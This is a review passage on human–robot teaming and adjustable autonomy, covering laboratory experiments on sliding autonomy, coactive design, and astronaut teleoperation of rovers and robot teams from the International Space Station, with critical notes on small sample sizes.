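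Sellner, Heger and colleagues, in *Coordinated Multiagent Teams and Sliding Autonomy for Large-Scale Assembly*, then gave three robots the harder job of building a square frame from four beams and four corner pieces. The corner pieces stood on casters and rolled away when pushed, which roughly imitated weightlessness. To attach a beam, a crane had to hold a corner piece still while a wheeled robot with an arm pushed the beam into it. A third robot carried the cameras that the other two relied on.

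The software divided most tasks into an action and the monitoring of that action, and either the person or the robots could take each part. When the camera robot lost sight of a marker, for instance, the person moved the camera, because people were better at guessing where to point it. The software then reported when it had recognised the marker, which only it could detect. In docking, the arm was good at inserting the beam, but the cameras were not precise enough to show reliably when the beam was fully in, so a person could watch for that on the video.

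#### How the robots decided to ask

To decide whether to ask for help, the software compared the expected time for the task if the robots made the next attempt with the expected time if the person did. For the robots, the formula is

expected time = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × (*f* + *r*)

where *p* is their chance of success, *s* is the time a successful attempt takes, *f* is the time a failed one takes, and *r* is the expected time to finish the job after a failure. The software estimated these values from earlier attempts, with separate records for each operator.

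Suppose the robots succeed 75 per cent of the time, taking 60 seconds when they succeed and 120 when they fail, while the person always succeeds in 110 seconds. If the robots go first and hand over after a failure, the expected time is 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × (120 + 110), or about 103 seconds, slightly faster than asking the person at once. But in this task, one failure was a good predictor of more. If the robots' chance of success falls to 30 per cent after a failure, trying again before handing over would take an expected 179 more seconds, compared with 110 for the person, so the robots should ask for help after the first failure.

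This resembles the way the Electric Elves chose when to hand over a decision, but it doesn't account for the person's other work. The software could ask the same operator for help with several tasks at once, then wait while the operator dealt with them one by one. The operator could not easily refuse a task, because if they handed it back, the software repeated its calculation, usually reached the same answer and returned the task.

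#### Four ways to share the work

Sellner and colleagues had hoped to recruit outsiders, but after 14 hours of training, novices were still three times slower than experts. They used two members of the project instead. Each attached one beam at a time, in 48 trials with the modes in random order, and the robots attached another 24 beams by themselves:

| Mode | Who could transfer control | What the operator was doing | Runs |
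|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Nobody | Controlling everything by video | 24 |
| System-initiative | The robots, by asking for help | Another task, with the screens off, until a sound called for help | 32 |
| Mixed-initiative | The robots or the operator | Watching constantly and taking over whenever that looked faster | 40 |
| Full autonomy | Nobody | No operator | 24 |

Teleoperation took an average of 729 seconds per beam for one operator and 911 for the other. All the modes with some autonomy averaged between 437 and 492 seconds. Working alone, the robots succeeded in 75 per cent of their runs, while the teleoperators succeeded in 96 per cent and the shared modes generally fell in between. On a standard questionnaire after each run, the operators reported about twice the workload for teleoperation as for the shared modes.

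The shared modes therefore kept most of the robots' speed and gained some of the operators' reliability. Differences in reliability compound over the four beams of a complete frame. If each beam has an independent 75 per cent chance of success, all four go up without a failure only 32 per cent of the time. At 96 per cent per beam, the figure is 85 per cent.

The samples are small, though. The success rates correspond to 18 of 24 runs for full autonomy and 23 of 24 for teleoperation. If the two were equally reliable, a gap that large would still occur by chance about one time in ten. The operators had also helped develop the system, so the results reflect expert performance and are very weak evidence of how a newly trained astronaut would do.

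The average times exclude failed runs, which makes the less reliable modes look better. But if a failed attempt took as long as a successful one and the robots could try again, full autonomy would still average a little under ten minutes per completed beam, compared with about fourteen for teleoperation. The comparison would be very different if a failure in orbit damaged the beam or sent it drifting away.

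Heger and Singh (2006), in *Sliding Autonomy for Complex Coordinated Multi-Robot Tasks*, found the same pattern of speed close to that of full autonomy, reliability close to that of teleoperation, and lower workload. Since they came from the same group and used a similar task, their result adds only a little independent support.

### Where mixed initiative helps

The Carnegie Mellon experiment varied the robots' self-directedness without changing their abilities, which the field trials had not managed to do. But the two shared modes differed in more than who could transfer control. The operator watched constantly under mixed initiative, but under system initiative was busy with something else and could see nothing until the robots requested help. If mixed initiative prevented more failures, the reason may have been the operator's right to interrupt, the constant watching, or both.

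An operator can't prevent a mistake without seeing it coming. The benefit of mixed initiative depends on how many failures the robots miss. Suppose the robots would fail in 25 runs out of 100 and can detect 10 of those failures in advance. An operator who waits to be asked, as under system initiative, can rescue at most 10 runs. The other 15 need an operator who is watching and free to step in. One of the two operators was no more successful under system initiative than the robots were alone, as one would expect if the robots often failed to detect problems.

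At about eight minutes a run, watching 100 runs takes more than 13 hours of somebody's full attention, or nearly an hour for each of those 15 beams. With a cheap beam in a workshop, it would be better to let the robots fail and try again, but an hour of an operator's time on Earth is well worth it for a beam that had to be launched by rocket.

Mixed initiative did not make the work faster. One operator was slower on average with it than under system initiative, though the difference was not statistically significant. Sellner and colleagues suspected that this operator was overeager and took over tasks that the robots would have finished sooner. Being able to interrupt helps only if the operator can judge when to do so, and an operator told to look for opportunities to interrupt will probably do so too often.

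One operator reported a low workload under system initiative, while the other found it frustrating. Sellner and colleagues attribute this to the software calling strong operators most often, because they are better than the robots at more tasks. A strong operator may have barely returned to other work when the next request arrives, while a weaker one might wait on call for 15 minutes with almost nothing to do. The researchers recommend system initiative when one person oversees several teams and the robots are good at detecting their own errors, and mixed initiative when the robots miss most of their failures or the operator is very skilled.

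Some tasks may be done better without shared control. Sellner and colleagues describe an experiment by Nielsen, Goodrich and Crandall in which one person and three robots built a map together. The operator's workload tended to fall as the robots became more autonomous, but the team performed best under teleoperation.

A cleaner test would have separated the effect of being allowed to interrupt from the effect of having enough attention free to do so. Using the same robots and screens, half the operators could watch throughout while the other half had another task, and only some in each half would be allowed to take over uninvited. Research has paid less attention than it should to whether teams can adjust in this way. In *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 133 papers from 2007 to 2024 that tested agents with real participants, and found that many did not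 explicitly address adaptability or connect it with how a team develops over time.

### What a switch costs

When an operator turns back to a robot, its performance usually keeps falling at first, because the operator has to work out what is happening. Crandall and colleagues estimated this delay, the switching cost, from how long performance took to start rising substantially, but warned that the estimate might not always be accurate. Because performance falls during the delay, the operator has to turn back before it reaches the threshold. The delay therefore lengthens the interaction and shortens the time the operator can safely be away.

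Sellner and colleagues tried using recordings to make it easier for people to step in and help a robot. In their second experiment, 32 people played a video game until a robot needed help with a docking attempt. They then saw a still picture or a replay of the last 5, 10 or 20 seconds, and had to say which of seven errors had occurred. Some saw only the video from the camera robot, while others also had a simplified drawing of the beam and corner piece, extra video views or all of these.

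People answered fastest after a replay of 5 to 10 seconds, with either the camera robot's video alone or the video plus the drawing. Answer times included the whole clip, which people had to watch before answering, so a short replay saved more time than it took to watch. A 20-second replay and the extra video views each made answers slower but more accurate.

Whether a shorter or longer clip is better depends on the consequences of a wrong answer. The recorded times did not include the time needed to fix the error after participants named it. An operator who saves ten seconds by watching a shorter clip could lose minutes trying to free a beam that wasn't stuck. The participants were also new to the system, and an expert might learn enough from a shorter clip.

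People rarely handed control back voluntarily, so the software treated an unusually long attempt as a failure and asked for control. But it timed the robots' attempt only from the handover. If a person struggled with a beam for three minutes and the robots then finished the job in ten seconds, the software recorded a quick success for the robots. After a few such handovers, it would overestimate the robots' speed and assign them jobs that the person should have done.

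The rest of the team also has to keep working while a person controls one of its members. In the frame experiment, the camera robot tracked the crane while the operator positioned it. Once the crane had secured the corner piece, the arm brought up the beam without further instructions. The operator could move the crane in any way, as long as they did the job the plan called for. If they undid earlier work or did another job first, the robots could no longer follow their progress through the plan.

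## How rising agent autonomy affects the team in experiments

The Carnegie Mellon robots attached a beam much sooner when they did more of the work themselves, but Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012), in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, doubted that more autonomy always helps a team. They expected it to save an agent's human partner some work but also to leave that person less aware of what the agent was doing. They predicted that beyond some point the loss would outweigh the gain. They tested this by raising an agent's autonomy in four steps while giving the person almost no help in keeping track of the agent.

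### Fetching blocks with an unseen partner

The task, Blocks World for Teams, is a computer game based on a classic planning problem. Players have to bring coloured blocks scattered among nine rooms to a drop zone in a set order of colours. In this experiment, the two players were a person and a software agent that took the person's orders. Neither could see the other, and each saw only the blocks in its current room.

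The agent made no mistakes and remembered every room it had visited and every block it had seen, so the researchers could rule out that people had trusted an unreliable machine too much. But it reported only that it had finished a task, so it didn't tell its partner if it passed a red block while looking for a blue one.

| Step | What the person could order | What the agent decided |
|---|---|---|
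| 1 | Single moves, such as entering a room or picking up a block | Nothing |
| 2 | Combined moves, such as going to a room and entering it | Nothing |
| 3 | Finding or delivering a block of a given colour | Which room to search next |
| 4 | Achieving the whole goal | Which room to search, which colour to handle, and whether to search or deliver |

At step 1, the person was in effect playing for both themselves and the agent. *RT4T*, by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, explains that step 2 automated most of the agent's actions, step 3 one of its two main decisions, and step 4 the other.

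The players were 24 students at Delft University of Technology, aged 19 to 39. They practised until they were good at a simplified version, then played once at each step.

### What the students noticed and what the clock showed

As the agent became more autonomous, the students found it less demanding and gave it fewer commands. They also found it harder to tell what the agent was doing and would do next, a problem the researchers call opacity.

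The researchers tested these rankings with a statistic that, for 24 people ranking four agents, ranges from 0 (no overall pattern) to 72 (everyone gives the same ranking), with values above 7.8 counted as significant. The statistic was 34.2 for burden and 49.7 for opacity, so the students agreed even more about losing track of the agent than about having less to do.

Fifteen of the 24 participants thought their team had performed best at step 3, and only four chose step 4, where the agent was fully autonomous. Participants also most wanted to play step 3 again. Their reasons included that the agent was predictable and that it was automatic but still left them in control.

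The completion times are much weaker evidence. On average, teams got faster and then slower again as autonomy rose, as the researchers had predicted, but differences that large would occur about one time in five even if autonomy had no effect. Johnson and colleagues also point out that 83 per cent of the students were fastest with an agent other than the fully autonomous one. But there were four agents, so 75 per cent would be expected even if all four were equally good. The difference is two students, and chance alone would produce a share at least that high about one time in four.

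The researchers think the times varied too much from run to run, by about 160 seconds, to reveal the time lost to poor coordination. For example, both players going after the same colour might waste 30 seconds. If 160 seconds is the standard deviation and the runs are independent, a comparison of two steps with 24 students has a margin of error of about 90 seconds. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 30 seconds would require about 450 students. The experiment showed that people lost track of the agent, but it was far too small to show whether this slowed the team down.

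Two kinds of error were far more common at step 4, the only step at which the agent could choose a colour for itself. The two players held the same colour at once, which hardly ever happened at other steps, and the agent got in its partner's way at doorways. Players lost ten blocks in the experiment, five of them at step 4, but ten is too few to support much of a conclusion.

The agent spent less and less time idle as its autonomy rose, but the teams entered about as many rooms and delivered about as many blocks as before. A finishing time doesn't show why the extra activity failed to increase output. In *RT4T*, Johnson and colleagues give the example of two robots that both complete a course in five minutes, although one has twice the top speed of the other. The faster robot must have lost time somewhere, perhaps by choosing bad routes. They therefore want researchers to measure what a team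 is equipped to do and how it adjusts during the work, as well as the result.

#### Autonomy or silence?

In step 4, the agent made one more decision itself, the person could no longer tell it which colour to fetch, and the agent never announced its choice. The researchers left out such announcements on purpose, to show what happens when a designer neglects them. But they did not test an equally autonomous agent that told its partner which block it was going for, so it is unclear how much of the trouble came from the agent's autonomy and how much from its silence.

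The experiment in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* comes closer to isolating the effect of the agent's silence. In every mission, an agent recommended a first and a second plan to a person managing several uncrewed vehicles. It was wrong in three of the eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions. When the researchers made the agent more transparent, people performed better and trusted it more, and their workload and response time did not increase. Keeping people informed can therefore help without burdening them, at least when the agent only recommends and the person decides.

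People seem to keep one another informed when they play the block game together. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues describe a pilot study in which twelve people played in teams of two to eight and could talk freely. About 60 per cent of their communication was about where the blocks were and how the work was going, although the teams could have finished without this information. When the order of colours became more complicated and the players depended more on one another, progress reports became the most common kind of message. The percentage is rough, because only twelve people took part, across six team sizes. The agent in the main experiment did not send these kinds of messages.

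### Designing for interdependence

Johnson and colleagues concluded that designers should first work out how people and machines will rely on each other, and then build the machine's autonomous abilities to suit. They call this approach coactive design. It covers required ("hard") dependencies, as when a robot cannot lift a load by itself, and optional ("soft") ones, as when a colleague mentions that it has started to rain. They suspect that handling soft dependencies well distinguishes great teams from good ones.

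Meeting one dependency can create another. A blind person who gets help from a guide dog then needs a way to tell the dog where to go. Designers should expect the same when they add a helpful function to a robot.

In *Coactive Design*, a longer paper with the same main title, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) say the parties need three properties to manage all this: observability, directability and predictability. Christoffersen and Woods had already asked for the first two, so that people could see what a machine is doing and redirect it. Predictability lets others rely on a party's actions when they plan their own. Coactive design applies all three properties to people as well, since a robot may need to know what a person is about to do.

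In Terrence Fong's earlier work on robot navigation, for example, a robot could steer around obstacles but could not always tell whether it could drive through one. When it was unsure, it sent the operator a picture and a yes-or-no question. The picture made the obstacle observable, the answer directed the robot, and the operator could count on the robot to ask before it went on. If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself.

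#### Picking up a hose

The method is a table in which the designer breaks a task into parts and rates, for each part, how well each party could do it and how much the other could help. Each rating is a colour. For the party doing the work, green means it can manage alone, yellow that it is not fully reliable, orange that it has some of the ability but not enough, and red that it has none. For the helper, green means its help would make the work more efficient, yellow that it would make the work more reliable, orange that its help is essential, and red that it cannot help.

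Johnson and colleagues used the method in 2013 to prepare for a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Each team's operator controlled a simulated humanoid robot through a connection with a delay of at least half a second. In one task, the robot had to pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn a valve. This is a simplified version of the analysis for picking up the hose:

| Part of the task | Can the robot do it? | Can the operator do it or help? | What the interface needs |
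|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the hose | No | Yes, on video | A way to show the operator the hose, and a way to tell the robot where it is |
| Take the steps towards it | Yes | Hardly, because of the delay | Very little, so the walking software has to be reliable |
| Position the hand | Usually | Usually, and each can help the other | A preview of where the arm can reach, and a way to correct it |
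| Check the grip | No | Yes, from a suitable angle | A view from any side, because the hand hides the hose |

The team met the first need with a yellow model of the hose, which the operator dragged into place on the screen to show the robot where the real hose was. To position the hand, the operator moved a virtual arm that turned red when the real arm could not reach the position. Operators used the virtual arm for 99 per cent of their arm commands in the five hose runs. The team had kept the option of moving individual joints, which was much clumsier, but three of the five runs would have failed without it.

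The team recorded a successful attempt to grasp and lift the hose and had the robot replay it automatically. The replay often failed. The table also suggests why, since the robot could not check its own grip and the replay gave the operator no chance to do so. The team then let the operator step through the recording and preview each action, but a bad step still meant starting again. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step. During the contest's hose runs, the robot used 50 of these recordings, half of them without any intervention. Eight failed, and the team recovered every time.

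IHMC won with 52 points out of 60, 13 more than the runner-up, in a field of 26 teams. To encourage autonomy, DARPA had limited how much data teams could send, and IHMC had deliberately accepted a penalty for using more. The victory alone is weak evidence for coactive design, because the teams also differed in walking software, operators and experience, and IHMC had worked hard to keep its robot from falling. The history of the recordings is stronger evidence, because the same team tried three arrangements of the same job, although it did not publish a count of the early failures.

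### A third axis

Bradshaw co-authored all these papers, including the earlier *Coactive Design* paper, which both criticizes and extends his and his colleagues' own framework. In it, Johnson and colleagues describe adjustable autonomy and most work on mixed initiative as "autonomy-centered". They object that such approaches concentrate on who does a task and who has the authority to decide, and pay too little attention to work that people and machines do together. They keep self-sufficiency and self-directedness as two axes and add a third for how well an agent supports interdependence, which covers both helping others and accepting help. Fong's robot did well at accepting help, because its navigation software could take an outside opinion into account.

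The block game shows why another axis might be useful. Between steps 3 and 4, the agent gains permission to choose a colour, and the person no longer knows which block it is after. The seven sets described earlier have no place to record that loss. They show only a gain, since the agent's permitted and achievable actions both increase and none of the sets gets smaller.

Still, the older framework covered hard dependencies well, because it counted access to a partner as a capability. It covered soft dependencies less well. If the cabin robot reports that it has checked half the lockers, everyone can do the same things as before, but a crew member can make a better choice about where to start. Under the older framework, a crew could require such reports as an obligation, but the framework gave designers no particular reason to think of them.

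The third axis is also less separate from the other two than it looks in a diagram. Reporting progress and accepting a correction are both abilities, so they already belong among the actions an agent can perform. Johnson and colleagues say that without some autonomy an agent can only be a burden to its team, and their 2014 paper links its main concepts to the original two dimensions. Coactive design is best understood as an extension of the framework and a criticism of the practice of adjusting one agent at a time.

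### Are levels still useful?

Johnson and colleagues criticize numbered levels of autonomy more harshly. They show how one system can get three different ratings. Suppose a computer picks an action when a person asks it to, gives the person time to stop it, and then carries it out. Sheridan's scale puts this around the middle. But the computer is fully self-sufficient, because it can do all of the work, and has no self-directedness, because it acts only on the person's initiative. Johnson and colleagues also complain that a level gives a designer no guidance except to build a system, try it, build another and compare.

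Some researchers still defend levels of automation. Mica Endsley, known for her work on situation awareness (people's grasp of what is going on around them), argued in a 2018 article that the level of automation remains a key part of designing autonomous systems. Designers always have to decide how much of each job to give the machine, and that decision affects how well people can follow what it does.

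The block experiment gives this defence some support. Johnson and colleagues had to rank their agents by autonomy before they could claim that performance began to fall at the highest level, and they used Sheridan and Verplank's levels to do it. The scale was little help in ranking steps 1 and 2, because the person made all the decisions in both, so the researchers relied on neglect time. Levels therefore seem good enough for stating a hypothesis or comparing experiments, but the IHMC team could not have learned from them to show its operator the back of the robot's hand. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

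### What happens when automation fails

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014), the largest comparison of this kind, combined the results of 18 experiments. It ranked systems by degree of automation, which is higher when a machine takes over later stages of a task, such as choosing or carrying out an action, or does more within a stage.

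A higher degree of automation improved performance as long as the automation worked, and it tended to reduce workload, though less consistently. But people understood the situation less well, and performance was worse when the automation failed. These harms were most likely to appear when the automation went from analysing information to selecting actions.

The block experiment matches part of this. More autonomy meant less work for the students and a poorer sense of what was happening. But the agent never failed, so the experiment could not show the most serious drawback, which is having to rescue a task that one has stopped following. Routine performance also did not clearly improve. Perhaps this was because the students were playing alongside the agent, so its choices could get in their way, whereas someone who only supervises a machine has no task of their own for it to disrupt.

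The turning point also differs. The agent made its first decision at step 3, when it began choosing rooms, and the students liked that version best. The agent's choice of room did not affect them much as long as they knew which colour it was looking for. This suggests that it matters which decision a machine takes over and who else needs to know the outcome, as well as whether it makes decisions at all.

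The trade-off may not be universal. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for it among professional operators in a realistic nuclear power plant simulator and did not find it. Trained crews with established routines may be able to keep track of a machine in ways that students in a laboratory cannot.

### Experiments with AI assistants

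Agents built on language models have made the question more practical, because they can take on open-ended work that the block-fetching agent could not. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) studied 248 people who used such an agent for six everyday tasks, including booking flights and paying by credit card. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out in a simulation, and the researchers varied how much the user took part in each stage. The agent worked well when the plan was good and the user stepped in where necessary during execution. But people too readily trusted plans that looked plausible. Seeing an agent's whole plan can still mislead users, so observability helps only if they can judge what they see.

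In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Lazaro and colleagues (2025) had 18 programmers try three versions of a coding assistant. One version waited for a request, and the other two could offer help unprompted. Programmers worked more efficiently with those two, but the assistants also disrupted their work. One of the two showed where it was working and what it was responding to, which reduced the disruption and made programmers more aware of what it was doing. This is close to the comparison missing from the block experiment, and the result is what Johnson and colleagues would have expected, although 18 people is again a small sample.

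The pattern therefore holds in part. Giving an agent more initiative often saves effort but makes the agent harder for people to follow or judge, and a better interface can partly restore their ability to do so. Neither the block experiment nor the newer results support a rule that the most autonomous agent always makes the worst teammate.

Recent reviews give reasons for caution about applying these findings outside the laboratory. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier review of 76 studies of people working with autonomous agents, most of which took place in laboratories and had limited relevance to real work. Wang and colleagues found that research has concentrated on how teams assign roles and coordinate work, and much less on how they form and how they improve over the long term. The Delft students played only one game with each agent, so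 they had little chance to learn how it chose its next colour. Someone who worked with the same agent for six months might learn to predict what it would do without progress reports, or might stop paying attention to it.

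## Tests with astronauts and analogue crews

Most participants in the laboratory experiments were students or members of the research team. Astronauts are harder to recruit, and time for tests on the space station is limited. Some researchers therefore work with analogue crews, people who live in a mock spacecraft or habitat on Earth. Astronauts and analogue crews resemble the eventual users much more closely than students do, but the tests are small and seldom compare one arrangement with another.

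### Driving a rover from the space station

In the summer of 2013, three astronauts on the International Space Station drove K10, a NASA Ames rover, around an imitation lunar landscape in California. The test, called Surface Telerobotics, rehearsed a mission in which the crew of a spacecraft some 65,000 kilometres beyond the Moon would use a rover to set up a radio telescope on the far side. K10 carried rolls of plastic film in place of the telescope's antennas.

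Fong, Bualat and colleagues (2014), in *Testing Astronaut-Controlled Telerobotic Operation of Rovers from the International Space Station*, put the round-trip signal time for that mission at 0.4 seconds. Between the station and the K10 rover, a signal's round trip took 0.5 to 0.75 seconds. An operator on Earth would in practice wait 10 to 20 seconds for a lunar rover to respond, mostly because of delays in the communication system.

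The astronaut usually sent K10 a prepared plan, such as driving to a spot and taking a panorama, and monitored the rover as it carried out the plan. If something went wrong, the astronaut could drive K10 with individual commands. Bualat, Fong and colleagues explain in *Surface Telerobotics* that ground controllers remained responsible for overall planning and major problems, while the astronaut handled minor ones. In slides also titled *Surface Telerobotics*, Fong adds that the astronauts' screens had no tools for writing a new plan. The astronauts could therefore take over the driving but could not change the rover's goals.

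None of the three had used K10 before. Each had an hour of training and then about two hours with the rover:

| Session | Astronaut | Jobs | Plans completed | Workload (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 June | Chris Cassidy | Survey the site, start unrolling the film | 6 of 6, then 5 or 6 of 7 | 2 to 3 |
| 26 July | Luca Parmitano | Unroll the film, start photographing it | 7 of 7, then 6 of 9 | 2 |
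| 20 August | Karen Nyberg | Finish unrolling the film, photograph it | 4 of 4, then 9 of 9 | 1 to 2 |

The two papers give different counts of the plans completed in Cassidy's second job. Bualat and colleagues count five and say the sixth stopped partway when a data connection on the rover failed. Fong and colleagues count six, although they also say he aborted one.

The workload ratings are very low. On the scale the astronauts used, 1 means an insignificant workload, and 3 still leaves enough spare capacity for any other task the person wants to do. An astronaut might be able to do something else while supervising a rover, but none of the three had a second task, so this was not tested.

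#### Planted problems

The researchers planted problems for the astronauts to solve, including obstacles that trapped the rover. Cassidy spent 16 per cent of the survey, or about eight minutes, driving K10 out of these traps. He did no manual driving while unrolling the film, because that part of the session had no traps. The amount of direct control in the test is therefore a poor guide to how much an astronaut would want or need on the Moon.

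Two of the five panoramas in the survey also pointed the wrong way, and Cassidy retook one of them. Fong and colleagues report that all the crew's interventions succeeded, but that success rate doesn't include problems on which nobody intervened.

#### How busy was the rover?

K10 covered 221 metres during Cassidy's 96-minute session. It averaged 40 centimetres a second when driving under a plan, a speed at which the whole distance would take just over nine minutes. Photographs, questionnaires, preparation, lost signals and other pauses took up the rest of the session.

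Bualat and colleagues classed about 65 per cent of the session as productive, including time when the rover stood still while Cassidy examined pictures or answered the researchers' questions. The figure is a fair measure of how well the person and the rover used the session together, but it overstates how long the rover was working.

The communication link dropped out for 1 to 20 minutes at a time. Bualat, Carey and colleagues (2014) report in *Preparing for Crew-Control of Surface Robots from Orbit* that nobody had to restart the link or the rover's task by hand afterwards. This result is useful for a spacecraft that will regularly lose contact with its rover, and it doesn't depend on the astronaut's skill.

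#### What the astronauts knew

At random moments, a second laptop displayed questions about what the rover was doing, what this meant and what would happen next. Each astronaut had to look away from the rover's display to answer. All three astronauts met the researchers' standard for all three kinds of awareness more than 67 per cent of the time. Fong and colleagues call this high and credit the three-dimensional display of the rover and its surroundings.

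The researchers had made each session harder, so they expected awareness to decline from the first session to the third, and it did. Workload ratings also fell. Perhaps the later astronauts watched the rover less closely, which would fit the laboratory finding that people lose track of a machine that saves them effort. But each session had a different astronaut, so differences between people could also explain the decline.

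K10's abilities stayed the same throughout, but the rover lost permission to choose its own path when an astronaut took over and regained it when the astronaut handed back control. The astronaut always initiated these changes. K10's software helped it avoid hazards, but the rover could not take over the driving from a person, so the test involved adjustable autonomy without the two-way transfer of control that Jiang and Arkin require for mixed initiative.

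### Astronauts in charge of several robots

In October 2012, Sunita Williams drove a small prototype rover in Germany from the International Space Station. This was the first experiment in METERON, a European Space Agency (ESA) project on controlling robots from orbit, and it tested a communication protocol rather than the rover or its operator.

Later METERON experiments tried two different ways to command a robot. In SUPVIS Justin, astronauts used a tablet to give tasks to Rollin' Justin, a humanoid robot at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). *Continued Advances in Supervised Autonomy User Interface Design for METERON SUPVIS Justin* (2019) describes how the robot inspected and repaired equipment in a mock Martian solar farm, using its own software to work out the movements. Analog-1 combined such commands with direct control through a device that let the operator feel the forces on a robot's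 arm. The project ended outdoors on Mount Etna, according to ESA's *Orbiting astronaut oversees robot team on Earth*.

Surface Avatar, which DLR led with ESA from 2022 to 2025, let astronauts choose between giving a robot task commands and controlling it directly, and moved from one robot to a team. *System Architecture and Design Considerations for the Humanoid Robot Rollin' Justin* (Bauer, Köpken and colleagues, 2025) describes the controls. The astronaut selects an object in the robot's camera picture, and the screen lists what the robot can do with it. Coloured outlines show the software's estimate of each object's position, which helps the astronaut catch a mistake before giving the command. For direct control, the astronaut uses a joystick to move the robot's head or base, and a force-feedback device to move its arm.

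The first sessions, in 2022, used only Justin. In July 2023, Frank Rubio commanded a team of three robots, and Justin placed a canister of samples on a mock lander. In 2024, Jeanette Epps and Tracy Dyson operated another team of robots, as DLR's *Surface Avatar* describes. Tasks across these sessions included repairing equipment, setting out seismometers and collecting rocks. Signals took about 0.8 seconds to make the round trip.

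Jonny Kim commanded four robots in the final session in July 2025. At one point he ran two at once (Marchand, 2025). ESA's four-legged robot Spot crossed the rocky ground by itself while Kim combined direct control of Justin with programmed actions. The researchers also staged an injury to another four-legged robot, Bert, and had Kim and the other robots deal with it (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *ISS robot teaming 'Surface Avatar' test successfully concludes*, 2025). Kim could also ask an AI chatbot called NealAI questions (Industrial Production, *ISS robotics experiment "Surface Avatar" successfully completed*).

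Permission and initiative varied in these sessions because the astronaut decided from task to task how much to leave to each robot. But the teams' capabilities, the tasks and the astronauts also changed, so the sessions, like the desert trials, can't isolate the effect of that choice.

#### Which mode do astronauts choose?

One aim was to find out which control mode astronauts would choose in practice, according to ISPR's *Teleoperation from space* (2023). Letting them choose is a good way to learn their preferences, but it makes the modes hard to compare because they will choose different modes for different jobs.

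Suppose that direct control and task-level commands both succeed 95 per cent of the time on easy jobs, but that on hard jobs direct control succeeds 60 per cent of the time and task-level commands 40 per cent. A sensible astronaut will give the robot task-level commands for the easy jobs and control it directly for the hard ones. The recorded success rate will then be 95 per cent for task-level commands and 60 per cent for direct control, although direct control was never the worse choice. To avoid this bias, researchers would have to assign the mode at random for some of the jobs.

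#### Taking over in the middle of a task

Switching modes normally means stopping one and starting the other. *Enhancing Scalable Autonomy Space Teleoperation with User Intervention During Task Execution* (Manaparampil, Köpken and colleagues, 2026) describes a smoother method that DLR tried in the 2025 session. While the robot works by itself, the force-feedback device guides the astronaut's hand along the robot's planned movement. The robot carries on as long as the hand follows this movement. If the astronaut pushes another way, the software treats this as a wish to intervene, and the astronaut can take over directly.

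This lets the astronaut feel the robot's next movement and quickly redirect it. It also suits small corrections, such as moving a gripper slightly to the left, that do not warrant stopping the task. However, the astronaut has to keep a hand on the device, so this arrangement would not free anyone to look after three other robots.

The delay also limits what the astronaut can prevent by intervening. If the arm moves at 10 centimetres a second, it travels 4 centimetres before the astronaut sees a mistake, a few more while the astronaut reacts, and another 4 before the correction arrives. That much travel may be acceptable near a rock but not near a glass instrument.

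Manaparampil and colleagues also ran a user study on the ground, using the same mock habitat and delay. Ground studies are better for comparing ways of taking over, because researchers can recruit more people and have each one repeat the task. The astronaut session can then test whether the preferred version still works in weightlessness, where pushing against a device also pushes the operator away from it.

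### Why the samples are so small

Bualat, Carey and colleagues explain that a test on the station normally takes 18 months to prepare, because the equipment needs safety certification and the crew needs procedures and a place in the timetable. Researchers may then get only three hours with one crew member.

Three sessions provide very little evidence about reliability. A system that fails in 63 per cent of sessions would still get through three in a row about one time in twenty, so even three perfect sessions would not quite rule out a failure rate that high. The individual plans provide more data, but they are not independent, because one astronaut's habits or one faulty cable can affect every plan in a session.

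Space agencies select astronauts carefully and train them for years on complicated equipment, so their low workload after an hour with K10 doesn't mean that anyone could learn to use it so quickly. But astronauts are the people who would drive a rover from orbit, and the novices in the Carnegie Mellon assembly project, who were still slow after 14 hours of training, were a poor guide to how astronauts would perform.

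Before 2013, NASA had spent hundreds of hours simulating such missions on the ground and had concluded that sending the rover prepared plans and monitoring them worked well. The K10 sessions used this method from the start. They showed that astronauts could use it in orbit, but did not compare it with driving the rover by hand or leaving the rover to controllers on Earth, so a larger sample would not have shown whether it was better.

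A partial comparison might have been possible within the same sessions. The simulated telescope had three arms, so each astronaut could have unrolled one with a prepared plan and another by hand, with the order varied between astronauts. With three people, the result would still have been rough, but it would at least have compared the two methods for each astronaut.

An astronaut's role in a test is also weak evidence that the job needs an astronaut. Smith, Mott and Williams (2024), in *Perspectives on Level of Autonomy Decisions in Space Robotics*, interviewed five people who work in the field. One said of an earlier mission that "we didn't really need humans there", but that the designers had given astronauts something to do so they would feel involved. Another company let people abort an operation because this increased trust, even though an abort at the wrong moment could increase the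 danger. These are reasonable motives on a long voyage, but they have little to do with how well the work gets done.

### Robots in the cabin

The Personal Satellite Assistant never got beyond ground prototypes, but NASA put other flying robots in the space station. *Development and Testing of the Smart SPHERES Telerobotic Free-Flyer*, by Fong, Bualat and colleagues, describes one that astronauts or ground controllers could operate. NASA wanted it to survey the cabin, take inventory and move a camera around. In 2013, the team tested having the crew operate the robot remotely and tried to locate it using the station's wireless network.

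Its successor, Astrobee, arrived in 2019 and consists of three cube-shaped robots, each about 30 centimetres across. They use fans to move through the cabin and return to a dock to recharge. They can hold on to a handrail with an arm, which saves power when they only need to watch something. Researchers have used them mainly for experiments on navigation, sensors and control software.

Ground controllers can command an Astrobee robot through a graphical interface, as Bauer and colleagues note, and astronauts can operate it too. Either group can steer it from place to place or give it a plan to carry out. Researchers can also load their own software to fly it. Choosing between steering and a plan changes how much the robot may decide for itself, while new software or a new sensor changes what it can do.

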